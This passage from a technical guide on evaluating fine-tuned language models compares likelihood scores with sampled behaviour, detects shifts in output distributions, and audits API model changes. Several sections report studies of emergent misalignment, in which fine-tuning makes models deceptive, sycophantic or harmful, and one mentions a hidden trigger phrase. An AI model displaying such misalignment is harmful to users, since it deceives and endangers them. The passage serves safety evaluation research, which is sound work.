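Goodfire states that the method does not measure how common a behaviour is and would overestimate it. An evaluator cannot correct for this by dividing by a standard factor, because the factor varies between models. Amplification made the behaviour about 330 times as common in the Llama model and 100 times as common in the model with the trigger. For OLMo the factor was probably above 600, since the behaviour appeared in none of 50,000 generations without amplification, which puts its ordinary rate below about 6 in 100,000. An amplified rate of 1 in 30 could therefore correspond to a real rate of 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 20,000.

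To get a rate, the evaluator can write a grading rule for the behaviour and go back to plain sampling. The evaluator can also sample from the amplified model and reweight the results by importance sampling, since the amplified model's token probabilities are known exactly. The second method requires turning off top-p sampling, which Goodfire used in the Llama and OLMo experiments, and it works only if the answers are short enough, or the amplification weak enough, to keep the importance weights reasonably even.

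## Do likelihood scores track what the model generates?

An evaluator can compare two models without generating anything by calculating the probability each assigns to a text chosen in advance. This avoids generation noise, so it can reveal changes that would take hundreds of thousands of generations to find. But these likelihood scores do not estimate expected correctness, and they can rise substantially while the model's behaviour stays the same or changes in the opposite direction.

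### Scoring a fixed text

The evaluator gives the model a question followed by a fixed answer y, and reads the probability of each token in the answer given everything before it. This takes one forward pass. The model never gets to choose a token, so the calculation follows the fixed text even where the model would have written something else. Adding up the logarithms gives the log probability of the whole answer:

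log P(y) = log P(y_1) + log P(y_2 | y_1) + log P(y_3 | y_1, y_2) + …

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A rise of 1 nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7, and a rise of 2.3 nats multiplies it by 10. Evaluators use this quantity in several forms:

- The reference log probability is log P(y) for one correct answer, often the model solution that comes with the test.
- Bits per byte is −log₂ P(y) divided by the number of bytes in the answer, which is one byte for each plain English character. A 20-character answer with a probability of one in a million scores about 1.0. Lower is better.
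- The log-probability margin is log P(y⁺) − log P(y⁻), where y⁺ is a fixed answer that shows the behaviour of interest and y⁻ is one that does not. Some evaluators first divide each log probability by the number of tokens.

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) used three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to score a fixed reply that expressed a wish to kill dangerous humans. The instruction-tuned version gave the reply a much lower probability than the original model did. After further fine-tuning on insecure code, the reply's probability returned close to the original model's level. Giordani takes this as a sign that the further fine-tuning had worn away earlier safety training. The comparison takes only three forward passes, but it does not show how often any of the models would write something harmful.

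A likelihood score covers only one accepted answer, unlike the exact calculation of p_i for short answers. If the scored answer is long, its probability is a negligible part of p_i.

### The case for likelihood scores

Likelihood scores can separate models that are too weak to solve any of the test problems. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Signal and Noise*, using 30 tests and models of 60 million to 32 billion parameters. They define signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of similar-sized models, divided by the group's average. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few training checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores. If the ratio of signal to noise is near 1, the gap between the highest and lowest scores is about as large as a single model's typical fluctuation late in training.

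The table compares each test's usual score, such as accuracy, with bits per byte on the correct answers. The signal-to-noise ratios are for models with 1 billion parameters. The last two columns show how often two training datasets ranked in the same order at 150 million parameters as at 1 billion. Guessing would give 50%. MBPP tests basic Python programming, Minerva MATH tests mathematics, and HellaSwag and PIQA test common sense.

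| Test | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Same ranking, usual score | Same ranking, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

The gains are largest in mathematics and programming, where small models solve almost nothing, so accuracy has little to measure. When Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict the score of a 13-billion-parameter model, using bits per byte reduced the prediction error on 73% of the tests. But it raised the error from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading test, and from 3.5% to 18.6% on the quiz questions of Jeopardy.

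These experiments concern pretraining decisions, such as which text to train a new model on. The paper ranks both the small and the large models by the same score, so the 95.3% for MBPP means that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones, not that it predicts which larger model will write more working programs. Fine-tuning also often changes the style of a model's answers, which can change the probability of a reference answer without any change in ability.

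A likelihood score is more reliable when the evaluator only wants to know whether training had any effect on the model. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) proposes a way to check whether a company has trained a model on documents that it promised not to use. An auditor puts a rare marker in some documents, uploads them to the service, and gives good ratings to answers that contain a distinctive pattern, such as a short string of emojis. If the company uses these conversations for reinforcement learning and includes the documents, the model should become slightly more likely to write the pattern when it sees the marker. The auditor measures the pattern's log probability at a fixed point in an answer, with and without the marker, and averages the difference over many documents.

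Chen and colleagues chose this score because the effects are weak, and measuring them by sampling would take many generations per question. The average difference was about 0.08 nats, or an 8% increase in the pattern's probability. If the pattern normally appeared in 1% of answers, detecting a rise to 1.08% by sampling would take about 230,000 generations with the marker and another 230,000 without it.

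The audit was tested on 100 models for each of two data sets, half trained with the documents and half without. On the first data set, it detected 67% of the violating models and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. The interval around the 67% runs from 33% to 77%. The signal was strong in some violating models and undetectable in others, and scoring each model more precisely would not change this variation.

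The main weakness of likelihood scores is that they measure the probability of one fixed answer, when in most evaluations the behaviour of interest can take many forms. The audit avoids this weakness because the auditor chose the exact pattern that the ratings rewarded.

### What a fixed answer leaves out

Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a reference solution from 10^−40 to 10^−35, a large increase of 11.5 nats in log probability. A billion generations from either model would still almost certainly not include that solution, and the model's expected correctness may not have changed at all.

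Much of a long answer's log probability depends on wording. In a 100-token solution, for example, the final number may be the only token that decides whether the answer is right. If fine-tuning raises the probability of that token from 10% to 90%, the log probability of the solution rises by 2.2 nats. If fine-tuning instead multiplies the probability of each of the other 99 tokens by 1.05, the log probability rises by 4.8 nats. A model that has only picked up the style of the reference solutions can therefore gain more log probability than one that has learned to get the number right.

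The score can also fall when the model improves, as in the earlier example where fine-tuning moved probability from "8/5" to "1.6". Fine-tuning may also move probability from one wrong answer to another, which changes the score of any wrong answer the evaluator has chosen in advance but does not affect accuracy.

A short formula separates behaviour from wording. Let h be the probability that a generation is harmful, and let y be one particular harmful answer. Then P(y) is h times the share of y among all harmful answers, so

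log P(y) = log h + log(share of y among harmful answers)

The evaluator wants to know h, but the score also includes the share. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use the same kind of split to show that probability can move among the aligned answers, or among the non-aligned ones, without changing how often either kind occurs. The formula also limits how much a change in h can raise the score. If h starts at 1%, even a rise to 100% would add only 4.6 nats, so any increase beyond that must come from the share.

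The margin compares two fixed answers, one harmful (y⁺) and one harmless (y⁻):

margin = log(h / (1 − h)) + log(share of y⁺ among harmful answers) − log(share of y⁻ among harmless answers)

If fine-tuning multiplies both shares by the same number, the changes cancel, and the margin changes by the same amount as the log odds of harmful behaviour. This is why evaluators match the two answers in length and style. If the changes do not cancel, the margin can rise even when the model has become safer. For example, a fall in h from 5% to 1% lowers the log odds by 1.65 nats, but if the share of the fixed harmful answer also grows tenfold and the other share stays the same, the margin rises by 0.65 nats.

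### Margins and emergent misalignment

Margins are useful to researchers who study emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, made a margin the main measure in experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The margin used 195 pairs of answers to 75 prompts, all sampled from models that were already misaligned. Nadaf gives three reasons for preferring it to the rate at which a judge model found sampled answers misaligned:

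- The judge's scores were too coarse. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100, and more than four fifths of one fine-tuned model's answers scored exactly 20 or 30.
- Judged rates did not show the expected difference between models fine-tuned on insecure code and models fine-tuned on the same code presented as teaching material.
- The margin is differentiable, so Nadaf could calculate how the first step of training would change it.

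The third reason is sound, since the calculation requires a smooth function of the model's weights. The first is a good argument against this rate, but not against sampling. In one set of experiments, Nadaf dealt with the problem by averaging the judge's scores instead of counting those below 30, and the average still measures what the model writes.

The second reason is weaker because it assumes that the expected difference exists in this model. By the end of training, the margin had risen by 39.5 nats with insecure code and 35.0 with educational code. But the judged rate was lower for insecure code, averaging 3.9% over three training runs, compared with 7.3% over three runs for educational code. Each average comes from 1,200 generations, which makes the gap more than three times the standard error from generation noise. The rates come from only eight questions, so they are weak evidence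 about other questions. Still, the margin cannot simply be a more precise measurement of what the judged rate measures.

Another of Nadaf's experiments used the same 52 prompts for both measures. Nadaf fine-tuned one model on bad examples in four subjects, including medicine and finance, and another on the same amount of benign material. The table shows the changes in log probability from the original model, in nats, and the judged rates after fine-tuning. The margins follow from the other two columns.

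| Training data | Fixed misaligned answers | Fixed aligned answers | Margin | Sampled answers judged misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad examples | +128.2 | +83.9 | +44.4 | 26.9% |
| Benign material | +115.2 | +77.2 | +38.0 | 1.0% |

Both measures rank the bad examples above the benign material, but the size of the gap differs greatly between them. After benign training, 99% of the model's answers were not misaligned, yet the second row's margin alone might suggest that the training had made the model dangerous. By the formula for log P(y), a change in behaviour could account for a rise of 115 nats only if the original rate of misaligned answers had been about 1 in 10^52. Nearly all of the rise must therefore come from the wording of the fixed answers.

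Nadaf does not explain why every kind of fine-tuning raises the margin, but answer length may be part of the reason. The two answers in a pair could differ by up to 96 tokens, and the clearly misaligned ones tended to be long. If fine-tuning makes every token slightly more probable, the log probability of the longer answer rises more.

Comparing the two fine-tuned models with each other removes most of this shared rise. Their margins differ by 6.3 nats, and their rates of 1.0% and 26.9% differ by about 3.6 nats in log odds. The two differences are at least of similar size, although the second is rough because it uses rates averaged over all the prompts. A model fine-tuned on harmless data is therefore a much better baseline for a margin than the original model.

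The choice of likelihood score can reverse a conclusion. Nadaf compared the model trained jointly on all four subjects to one made by adding the weight changes from four separate fine-tuning runs. The jointly trained model was 12.6 nats higher on the misaligned answers alone but 9.2 nats lower on the full margin. Nadaf had chosen the first score in advance and concludes that spreading bad data over several subjects makes misalignment worse. The judged rates do not clearly show whether it does. The model trained on all four subjects was not reliably worse than the single-subject models were on average, and a model trained on only code and finance had the highest rate, at 41.0%.

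### Measuring margins and generations side by side

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, measured a margin in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. Their margin is an average per token, so its values are much smaller than Nadaf's. They warn that it does not directly estimate how often a model generates misaligned answers, which they measured separately by sampling answers.

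| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in margin from fine-tuning, 50 prompts | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.412 |
| Rise in margin from fine-tuning, 10 other prompts | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.290 |
| Misaligned generations, 168 prompts | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% |
| Margin after fine-tuning, 9 prompts | −0.009 | 0.013 | −0.022 |
| Misaligned generations, same 9 prompts | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |

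By both measures, all three models became more misaligned, and the financial model was the most misaligned. But the margins give little indication of how much worse it is. On the ten prompts, its margin rose by only 0.006 more than those of the other two models, while its rate of misaligned generations on the larger set was more than 7 points higher, a gap over four times the standard error from generation noise. On the nine prompts, the sports model had the lowest margin but a higher rate than the medical model.

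A model can have a margin near zero and still often give misaligned answers. On those nine prompts, all three margins were close to zero, meaning the fixed misaligned answer was about as probable per token as the fixed aligned one, yet between 39% and 51% of the sampled answers were misaligned. The medical model had written all the fixed answers, so the comparison may have favoured its style over that of the other two models.

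The measures gave more similar estimates of the effect of an intervention. Haseeb and Tahir looked for the attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) that contributed most to misalignment. They replaced the output of those heads with that of the same heads in the original model.

| Effect of the replacement, 9 prompts | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
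| Fall in margin | 0.057 | 0.120 | 0.100 |
| Fall in misaligned generations (points) | 16.0 | 38.2 | 30.6 |

Here the three models fall in the same order on both measures, and the effects are roughly proportional, at about 3 points for every 0.01 of margin. This is encouraging, but three models would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. The interventions also differed. The margins come from replacing the three heads that all the models had in common, while the generations come from replacing five heads in each model.

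### Behaviour can return when likelihood does not

Huang and colleagues tested whether behaviour and likelihood return to their original levels together when further training reverses an earlier round of fine-tuning. They first trained Gemma-2-2B on one kind of text, such as safe answers to harmful requests, for 128 to 1,024 steps. They then trained it on the opposite kind, such as unsafe answers, until the behaviour in its sampled answers returned to the original level. Finally, they measured the average log probability per token that the model assigned to the text from the first round. The table gives averages over three seeds.

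| First round of training | Original model | 128 steps, then reversal | 1,024 steps, then reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.38 | −1.15 | −1.04 |
| Positive film reviews | −2.99 | −2.88 | −2.86 |
| Harmful advice | −2.33 | −2.16 | −2.14 |

After 1,024 steps of fine-tuning and then reversal, the model gave safe answers about as often as it had at the start, but the log-probability of a typical 100-token safe answer was still about 34 nats higher than in the original model. That makes the answer several hundred trillion times as probable. The safety rates were supposed to match within half a percentage point, although a rate estimated from 1,000 sampled answers can have a standard error of up to 1.6 points.

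Some of the remaining likelihood probably has nothing to do with the behaviour. Training on negative film reviews also teaches a model how people write about films, which makes positive reviews more probable too. The difference between 128 and 1,024 steps is better evidence of a lasting trace, because both models went through a reversal. That difference is 0.10 nats per token for safe answers and about 0.02 for the other two kinds of text. For harmful advice, it did not grow steadily with the number of steps.

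The leftover likelihood may still matter for the model's future behaviour. When Huang and colleagues repeated the first round of training, models that had originally trained for longer relearned the behaviour faster. The leftover likelihood may therefore be a useful warning of how easily someone could bring back a harmful behaviour, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know how the model behaves now.

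### Calibrating a score before relying on it

Because agreement varies so much from case to case, an evaluator should check a likelihood score against sampled behaviour on some checkpoints before using it on others:

1. Choose at least five checkpoints that differ in the same way as the models to be compared. Include the original model and one fine-tuned on harmless text of a similar style.
2. Sample enough generations from each checkpoint, on the same prompts as the likelihood score, to tell their rates apart.
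3. Check that the score and the rate put the checkpoints in the same order, and that harmless fine-tuning barely moves the score.
4. Use the score only for checkpoints with the same original model and similar training, and sample from any checkpoint on which a decision depends.

Five checkpoints would fall in the right order by chance only 1 time in 120. If their accuracies are near 50% and about 10 points apart, 385 generations per checkpoint can distinguish any two neighbouring checkpoints with 80% power, so the calibration takes about 1,900 generations. After that, the evaluator can score hundreds of further checkpoints with forward passes alone.

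Calibrating a likelihood score on large differences gives less assurance about small ones, which evaluators most want the score to detect. Bad examples ranked above benign material on both Nadaf's margin and the judge's scores, but the two measures gave conflicting results for the much smaller difference between insecure and educational code. If a small difference in behaviour matters, the evaluator has to confirm it with the number of generations the sample-size formula requires. Without that confirmation, a shift in the score shows only that the output distribution has changed, which the next section covers separately.

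## Can the output distribution change while accuracy stays the same?

Very different output distributions can have the same accuracy, because grading reduces every answer to right or wrong and accuracy averages the results over questions. Fine-tuning can raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others, replace one wrong answer with another, or make a model more consistent without making it right more often. More generations make the accuracy estimate more precise, but an evaluator who looks only at the average will still miss these changes.

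### Gains that cancel losses

Suppose fine-tuning on mathematics makes a model better at arithmetic and worse at history, and a test has five questions on each.

| Question | p_i before | p_i after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| Arithmetic 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| Arithmetic 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| Arithmetic 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Arithmetic 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
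| History 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| History 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| History 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| History 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| History 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.60** | **0.60** | **0** |

Expected correctness is 60% both before and after fine-tuning because a 22-point rise in arithmetic cancels a 22-point fall in history. No number of generations would therefore reveal a difference between the two averages. If the evaluator had decided in advance to score the subjects separately, about 12 generations per question from each version would be enough to detect either shift with 80% power.

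An evaluator who has not divided the questions in advance can estimate ω², the variance of the true gains, with the small-K correction described earlier. Here ω² is 0.054, so the true gains have a standard deviation of 23 points. When the average gain is zero and ω² is clearly positive, accuracy has risen on some questions and fallen on others.

Such cancellation is common. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a model and a version compressed to run with less compute. The two versions had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Across all the comparisons, the typical share of questions that flipped between right and wrong was about five times the typical difference in accuracy.

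Fine-tuning can change many individual answers while barely changing accuracy. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions and then tested it on four unrelated tests. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, a net change of 0.05 points. Accuracy can also fall much more on one test than it does on average. When they trained a smaller model on another task, accuracy on the unrelated tests fell by 2.0 points on average but by 9.6 on the worst one.

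Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models before and after instruction tuning and found a pattern like the one in the table. The models lost the most in culture and general knowledge and gained the most in mathematics. They argue that forgetting one fact does not "average out" when a model recalls another.

Counting flips exaggerates the change, because a model that answers at random will flip some answers even if it is unchanged. Harmon and colleagues correct for guessing on multiple-choice tests, but their correction can be too small. Suppose a model has 70% accuracy on four-option questions. Under their assumptions, it knows 60% of the answers and guesses the other 40%. On a second run of the same model, 40% × 1/4 × 3/4, or 7.5%, of the questions would go from right to wrong by luck. Their formula subtracts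 only 3%, because it treats the questions guessed the first time and those missed the second time as unrelated. The remaining 4.5% would count as forgetting. A safer baseline is the number of flips between two runs of the original model.

A difference that is not significant does not show that accuracy has stayed the same, because the test may have been too small to detect a change. To show that accuracy has stayed the same, the evaluator sets a margin in advance, such as 2 points either way, and checks that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within it. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model differed by 0.6 points on 1,000 questions, and 17.7% of the questions flipped. Singh calculates that confirming equality to within 2 points would take 2,730 questions. Even if the true difference were zero, 2,730 questions would give only a 60% chance of confirming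 this, because both ends of the interval have to fall within the margin. An 80% chance would take about 3,800 questions.

In the running example of 100 questions, each with p_i = 0.5, showing that accuracy has changed by less than 3 points takes about 48 generations per question. That is slightly more than the 44 needed to detect a 3-point change.

### Different wrong answers

A model's errors can change without affecting accuracy. A chatbot that answered a question about a drug dose with "ask a pharmacist" before fine-tuning might give a dose ten times too high afterward. If the grader accepts only the correct dose, both answers score zero.

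Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Here, Move Less Elsewhere*, fine-tuned models to write code and compared their answers to the 1,319 GSM8K arithmetic questions before and after training. In eight checkpoints of Qwen3-8B trained with existing methods, an average of 17 answers went from right to wrong, 14 from wrong to right, and 15 from one wrong answer to another, so accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. In two other models trained with existing methods, many more answers changed, but about a third of the changes were again from one wrong answer to another.

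The way a model expresses its answers can change too. On a five-option test of common sense, the option Qwen3-8B gave the highest probability was right 85.5% of the time before fine-tuning and 85.2% after, averaged over the existing methods and a simplified version of Lin and colleagues' method. When the models had to write the letter of their answer, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 74.7%, mainly because the share of replies without a valid letter fell from 24.5% to 13.0%.

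Accuracy can also change while the output distribution stays the same. Singh changed only the rule that extracted the final number from one model's stored GSM8K answers, and the model's accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A comparison before and after fine-tuning therefore has to use the same extraction rule for both models, one that works for both answer styles.

### Sharper distributions

Fine-tuning can also concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, which researchers call sharpening. Suppose a model answers each of ten true-or-false questions correctly 60% of the time. After fine-tuning, it always gets six right and the other four wrong. Expected accuracy is 60% both before and after, so a user who asks each question once can expect six correct answers from either version.

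The two models differ for a user who takes a majority vote, which means sampling many answers and keeping the most common one. With 101 votes per question, the original model would be right about 98% of the time, but the sharpened model would still be right only 60% of the time.

A large gain in expected correctness can add almost no accuracy under majority voting. Wang gives the example of two models, one with an expected correctness of 60% on every question and the other with 90%. With enough votes, both get close to 100% accuracy, though the second model needs fewer votes to do so.

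In another of Wang's examples, the model with the higher average is the worse choice when it can make many attempts and a reliable checker can recognise a correct answer, as it can for a formal proof. Model A has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With seven attempts per problem, Model A solves more problems than Model B. With 50 attempts, Model A solves 99.5% of them, while Model B still solves half.

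This happened in the Cue-GRPO experiment described earlier. The two training algorithms had nearly the same accuracy on first answers, but one solved more problems at least once in 256 attempts, and this held for every seed.

Wang still recommends expected correctness for most controlled experiments, except when a change is likely to affect how sharp the distribution is. Reinforcement learning is one such change because it makes successful answers more probable. An evaluator can calculate the average score, the majority-vote score, and the share of questions solved at least once from the same K generations per question.

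### Equal rates of different behaviours

Like accuracy, a single rate of bad behaviour can stay the same while the output distribution changes. Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment as the share of misaligned answers to eight standard open-ended questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and toxic language. They applied it to 104 fine-tuned models, made by training eight open models on 13 data sets.

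The score for each behaviour is the rise in its rate as a fraction of the largest possible rise. For example, a rise from 60% to 70% scores 0.25. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the standard questions, the median gap in score was 0.28 on the behaviour where the two models differed most. Resampling the test items for a single model typically produced a gap of only 0.07. In 68% of the pairs, the scores for at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

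The standard rate tracks the overall amount of misalignment well. Its rank correlation with the average score over the eight behaviours was 0.84, and pairs with identical rates typically differed by 0.04 on that average. However, it is a poor measure of which kinds of misalignment are present, especially deception. Models trained on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the standard questions, even though their discrimination score had risen by 0.18.

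Some of the gaps are smaller than they look. Deception caused most of the largest disagreements, and the original models already deceived in 46% to 70% of cases. A gap of 0.28 in deception between two models fine-tuned from the same original is therefore only 8 to 15 percentage points. In many of the matching pairs, both rates are probably zero, since about a quarter of all possible pairs match exactly. Eight questions may have been too few to find the misalignment in those pairs. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so part of the difference between two models could come from the training seed.

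### Testing for any difference at all

If the evaluator does not know what kind of change to look for, a permutation test can show whether the outputs from before and after fine-tuning come from different distributions. The evaluator measures the distance between the two sets of outputs, then repeatedly shuffles outputs between the sets at random and measures the distance again. If the distributions are the same, the "before" and "after" labels are arbitrary, and the original distance should be similar to the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the original.

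In the ten-question example, a suitable distance is the absolute change in each question's share of correct answers, averaged over the questions. The shuffling is done separately for each question. With ten generations per question from each version, this test would detect the change about 80% of the time, even though both versions have the same average accuracy.

Token probabilities make such tests much cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a method for checking whether a company has changed the model behind a commercial service. It takes six steps:

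1. Send the model a prompt of a single letter, "x", and request one token of output together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Services that provide these usually return between 5 and 20.
2. Repeat the request ten times, and do the same later with the model that may have changed.
3. If a token is missing from one of the lists, fill in the lowest log probability on that list.
4. Average each token's log probability over the ten requests on each side.
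5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.
6. Shuffle the 20 responses into two groups of ten many times, and find the p-value as above.

Suppose a token's log probability averages −1.20 before fine-tuning and −1.26 after, so its probability falls from 30.1% to 28.4%. If the log probability varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference is clear with ten requests to each model, because its standard error is then about 0.009. Detecting the same change by counting how often each model writes the token would take about 10,600 generations per model.

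### Why identical requests return different log probabilities

The test needs repeated requests because a service rarely returns the same log probabilities twice. Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, and each token's log probability fluctuated around an average. The fluctuation comes partly from the effect of batching on rounding, described earlier. A provider may also send successive requests to different machines, whose hardware and software round differently. Sampling doesn't contribute, because the model computes the probabilities before it picks a token.

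These fluctuations hide any change in the model that is smaller than the service's ordinary variation. Averaging over more requests makes smaller changes detectable, but only if the fluctuations are random. If the provider moves the model to new hardware, the average may shift, and the test will then show a change even though the weights are the same. Developers who run an open model themselves can remove the fluctuations by using software whose results do not depend on batch size, so that any difference between two responses on the same machine comes from the model.

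The fluctuations matter less when an evaluator calculates accuracy from token probabilities. At a probability of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.02 in log probability corresponds to about 1 percentage point in probability. If the fluctuations are independent, they contribute about 0.1 percentage points to the standard error of the average over 100 questions.

### How small a change can the test find?

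Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered versions of five open models. They made each version by either fine-tuning the model, adding random noise to its weights, or setting some of its weights to zero. They compared the method with the permutation test on benchmark accuracy, using 100 algebra questions, and with a comparison of the text of 50-token answers to 25 prompts.

The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the test gives a higher result for an altered model than for the original compared with itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

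| Method | Area under the ROC curve | 95% interval | Tokens per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | 48 |
| Benchmark accuracy | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | about 220,000 |
| Comparing sampled text | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | about 49,000 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap widely, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its lower cost. It was also more sensitive to small changes and detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation.

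All three methods did badly on LoRA fine-tuning. LoRA trains two much thinner matrices and adds their product to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the version in this experiment would train about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the weak results to the small size of the updates. In one model, a LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step, and 256 LoRA steps moved them only about as far as one ordinary step.

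That gap probably depends on their choice of learning rate. They used 0.000001 for both kinds of training, but developers usually train LoRA at much higher rates. Lin and colleagues, for example, used rates 100 to 400 times as high for similar small additions to a model. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how detectable LoRA is in ordinary use.

### Prompts where two tokens are nearly tied

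Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), presents a method that needs only the output tokens. The method uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied.

At low temperature, such prompts are extremely sensitive to small changes in the model. Suppose two tokens are tied, and fine-tuning raises the log probability of one by 0.01 relative to the other. At temperature 1, that token's share of their combined probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of samples to detect. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a handful of samples is enough. If the tokens were not close to a tie, the model would write the same token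 at low temperature before and after fine-tuning, and sampling would not reveal the change.

To find these prompts, the evaluator sends many short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one distinct answer. Rounding produces exact ties that would otherwise almost never occur, and the fluctuations described above then determine the choice. The evaluator samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference. A later check takes three answers to each of five prompts.

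Three answers to one prompt would be too few. If two answers are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is only about 1 in 1,000.

This method had an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 on altered versions of nine open models, and 0.87 when the alteration was a single step of fine-tuning. The best alternative that also used only output text reached 0.61 for the same money and needed about 30 times as much to reach 0.88. The researchers found at least one near-tied prompt on 78% of 131 commercial services. They then monitored 53 services from an earlier selection for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider confirmed in its public log that it had replaced the model with a completely different one.

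### Testing as the answers come in

Ordinary significance tests require the evaluator to fix the number of generations in advance. Someone who checks the p-value after every batch and stops at the first significant result will get false alarms far more than 5% of the time. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that allows such checking.

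The test works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with an imaginary dollar and has both models answer each new batch of prompts. A separate program scores every answer for some behaviour, such as toxicity. The evaluator uses a small neural network, trained on the earlier batches, to bet on how the two models' scores will differ. If the scores come from the same distribution, no betting strategy is expected to make money, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop and report a change as soon as the total reaches $20. A tolerance setting reduces the winnings from each bet, so that betting on small differences is unprofitable.

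Richter and colleagues tried this method on three models whose safety training they had removed by further fine-tuning. With up to 2,000 answers per test, it detected almost 80% of changes even for the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original, and the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. When they compared two models with very different translation skills, about 100 samples were nearly always enough to detect the difference.

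The test compares the overall distribution of scores, so it can detect a change in which mild and severe toxicity both become more common while the average stays the same. It cannot detect the cancellation in the ten-question example. If answers are scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, 60% of the scores are 1 both before and after fine-tuning, and the network's input does not show which question each score belongs to. The test can also miss isolated changes, such as a new response to a hidden trigger phrase that never appears in the prompts.

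### What a detected change means

Log-probability tracking and near-tied prompts show that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. They can detect a single training step on one conversation, which few people would expect to affect accuracy. They may also detect a new graphics card or a software update. Richter and colleagues' test is more informative because the evaluator chooses which behaviour to test, but the evaluator still needs graded answers to find out which prompts are affected and how badly.

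These tests are more useful for checking that the intended models are being compared than for showing that fine-tuning changed the weights, which the developer already knows. If the original model runs on a commercial service, the evaluator can check that the provider has not altered it between the first and last measurements. The evaluator can also confirm that a service has loaded the fine-tuned version, which might be in doubt if its score is identical to the original's.

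A negative result does not prove that nothing has changed. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could shorten a model's answers by making the end token more likely, which might leave the first token's probabilities unchanged.
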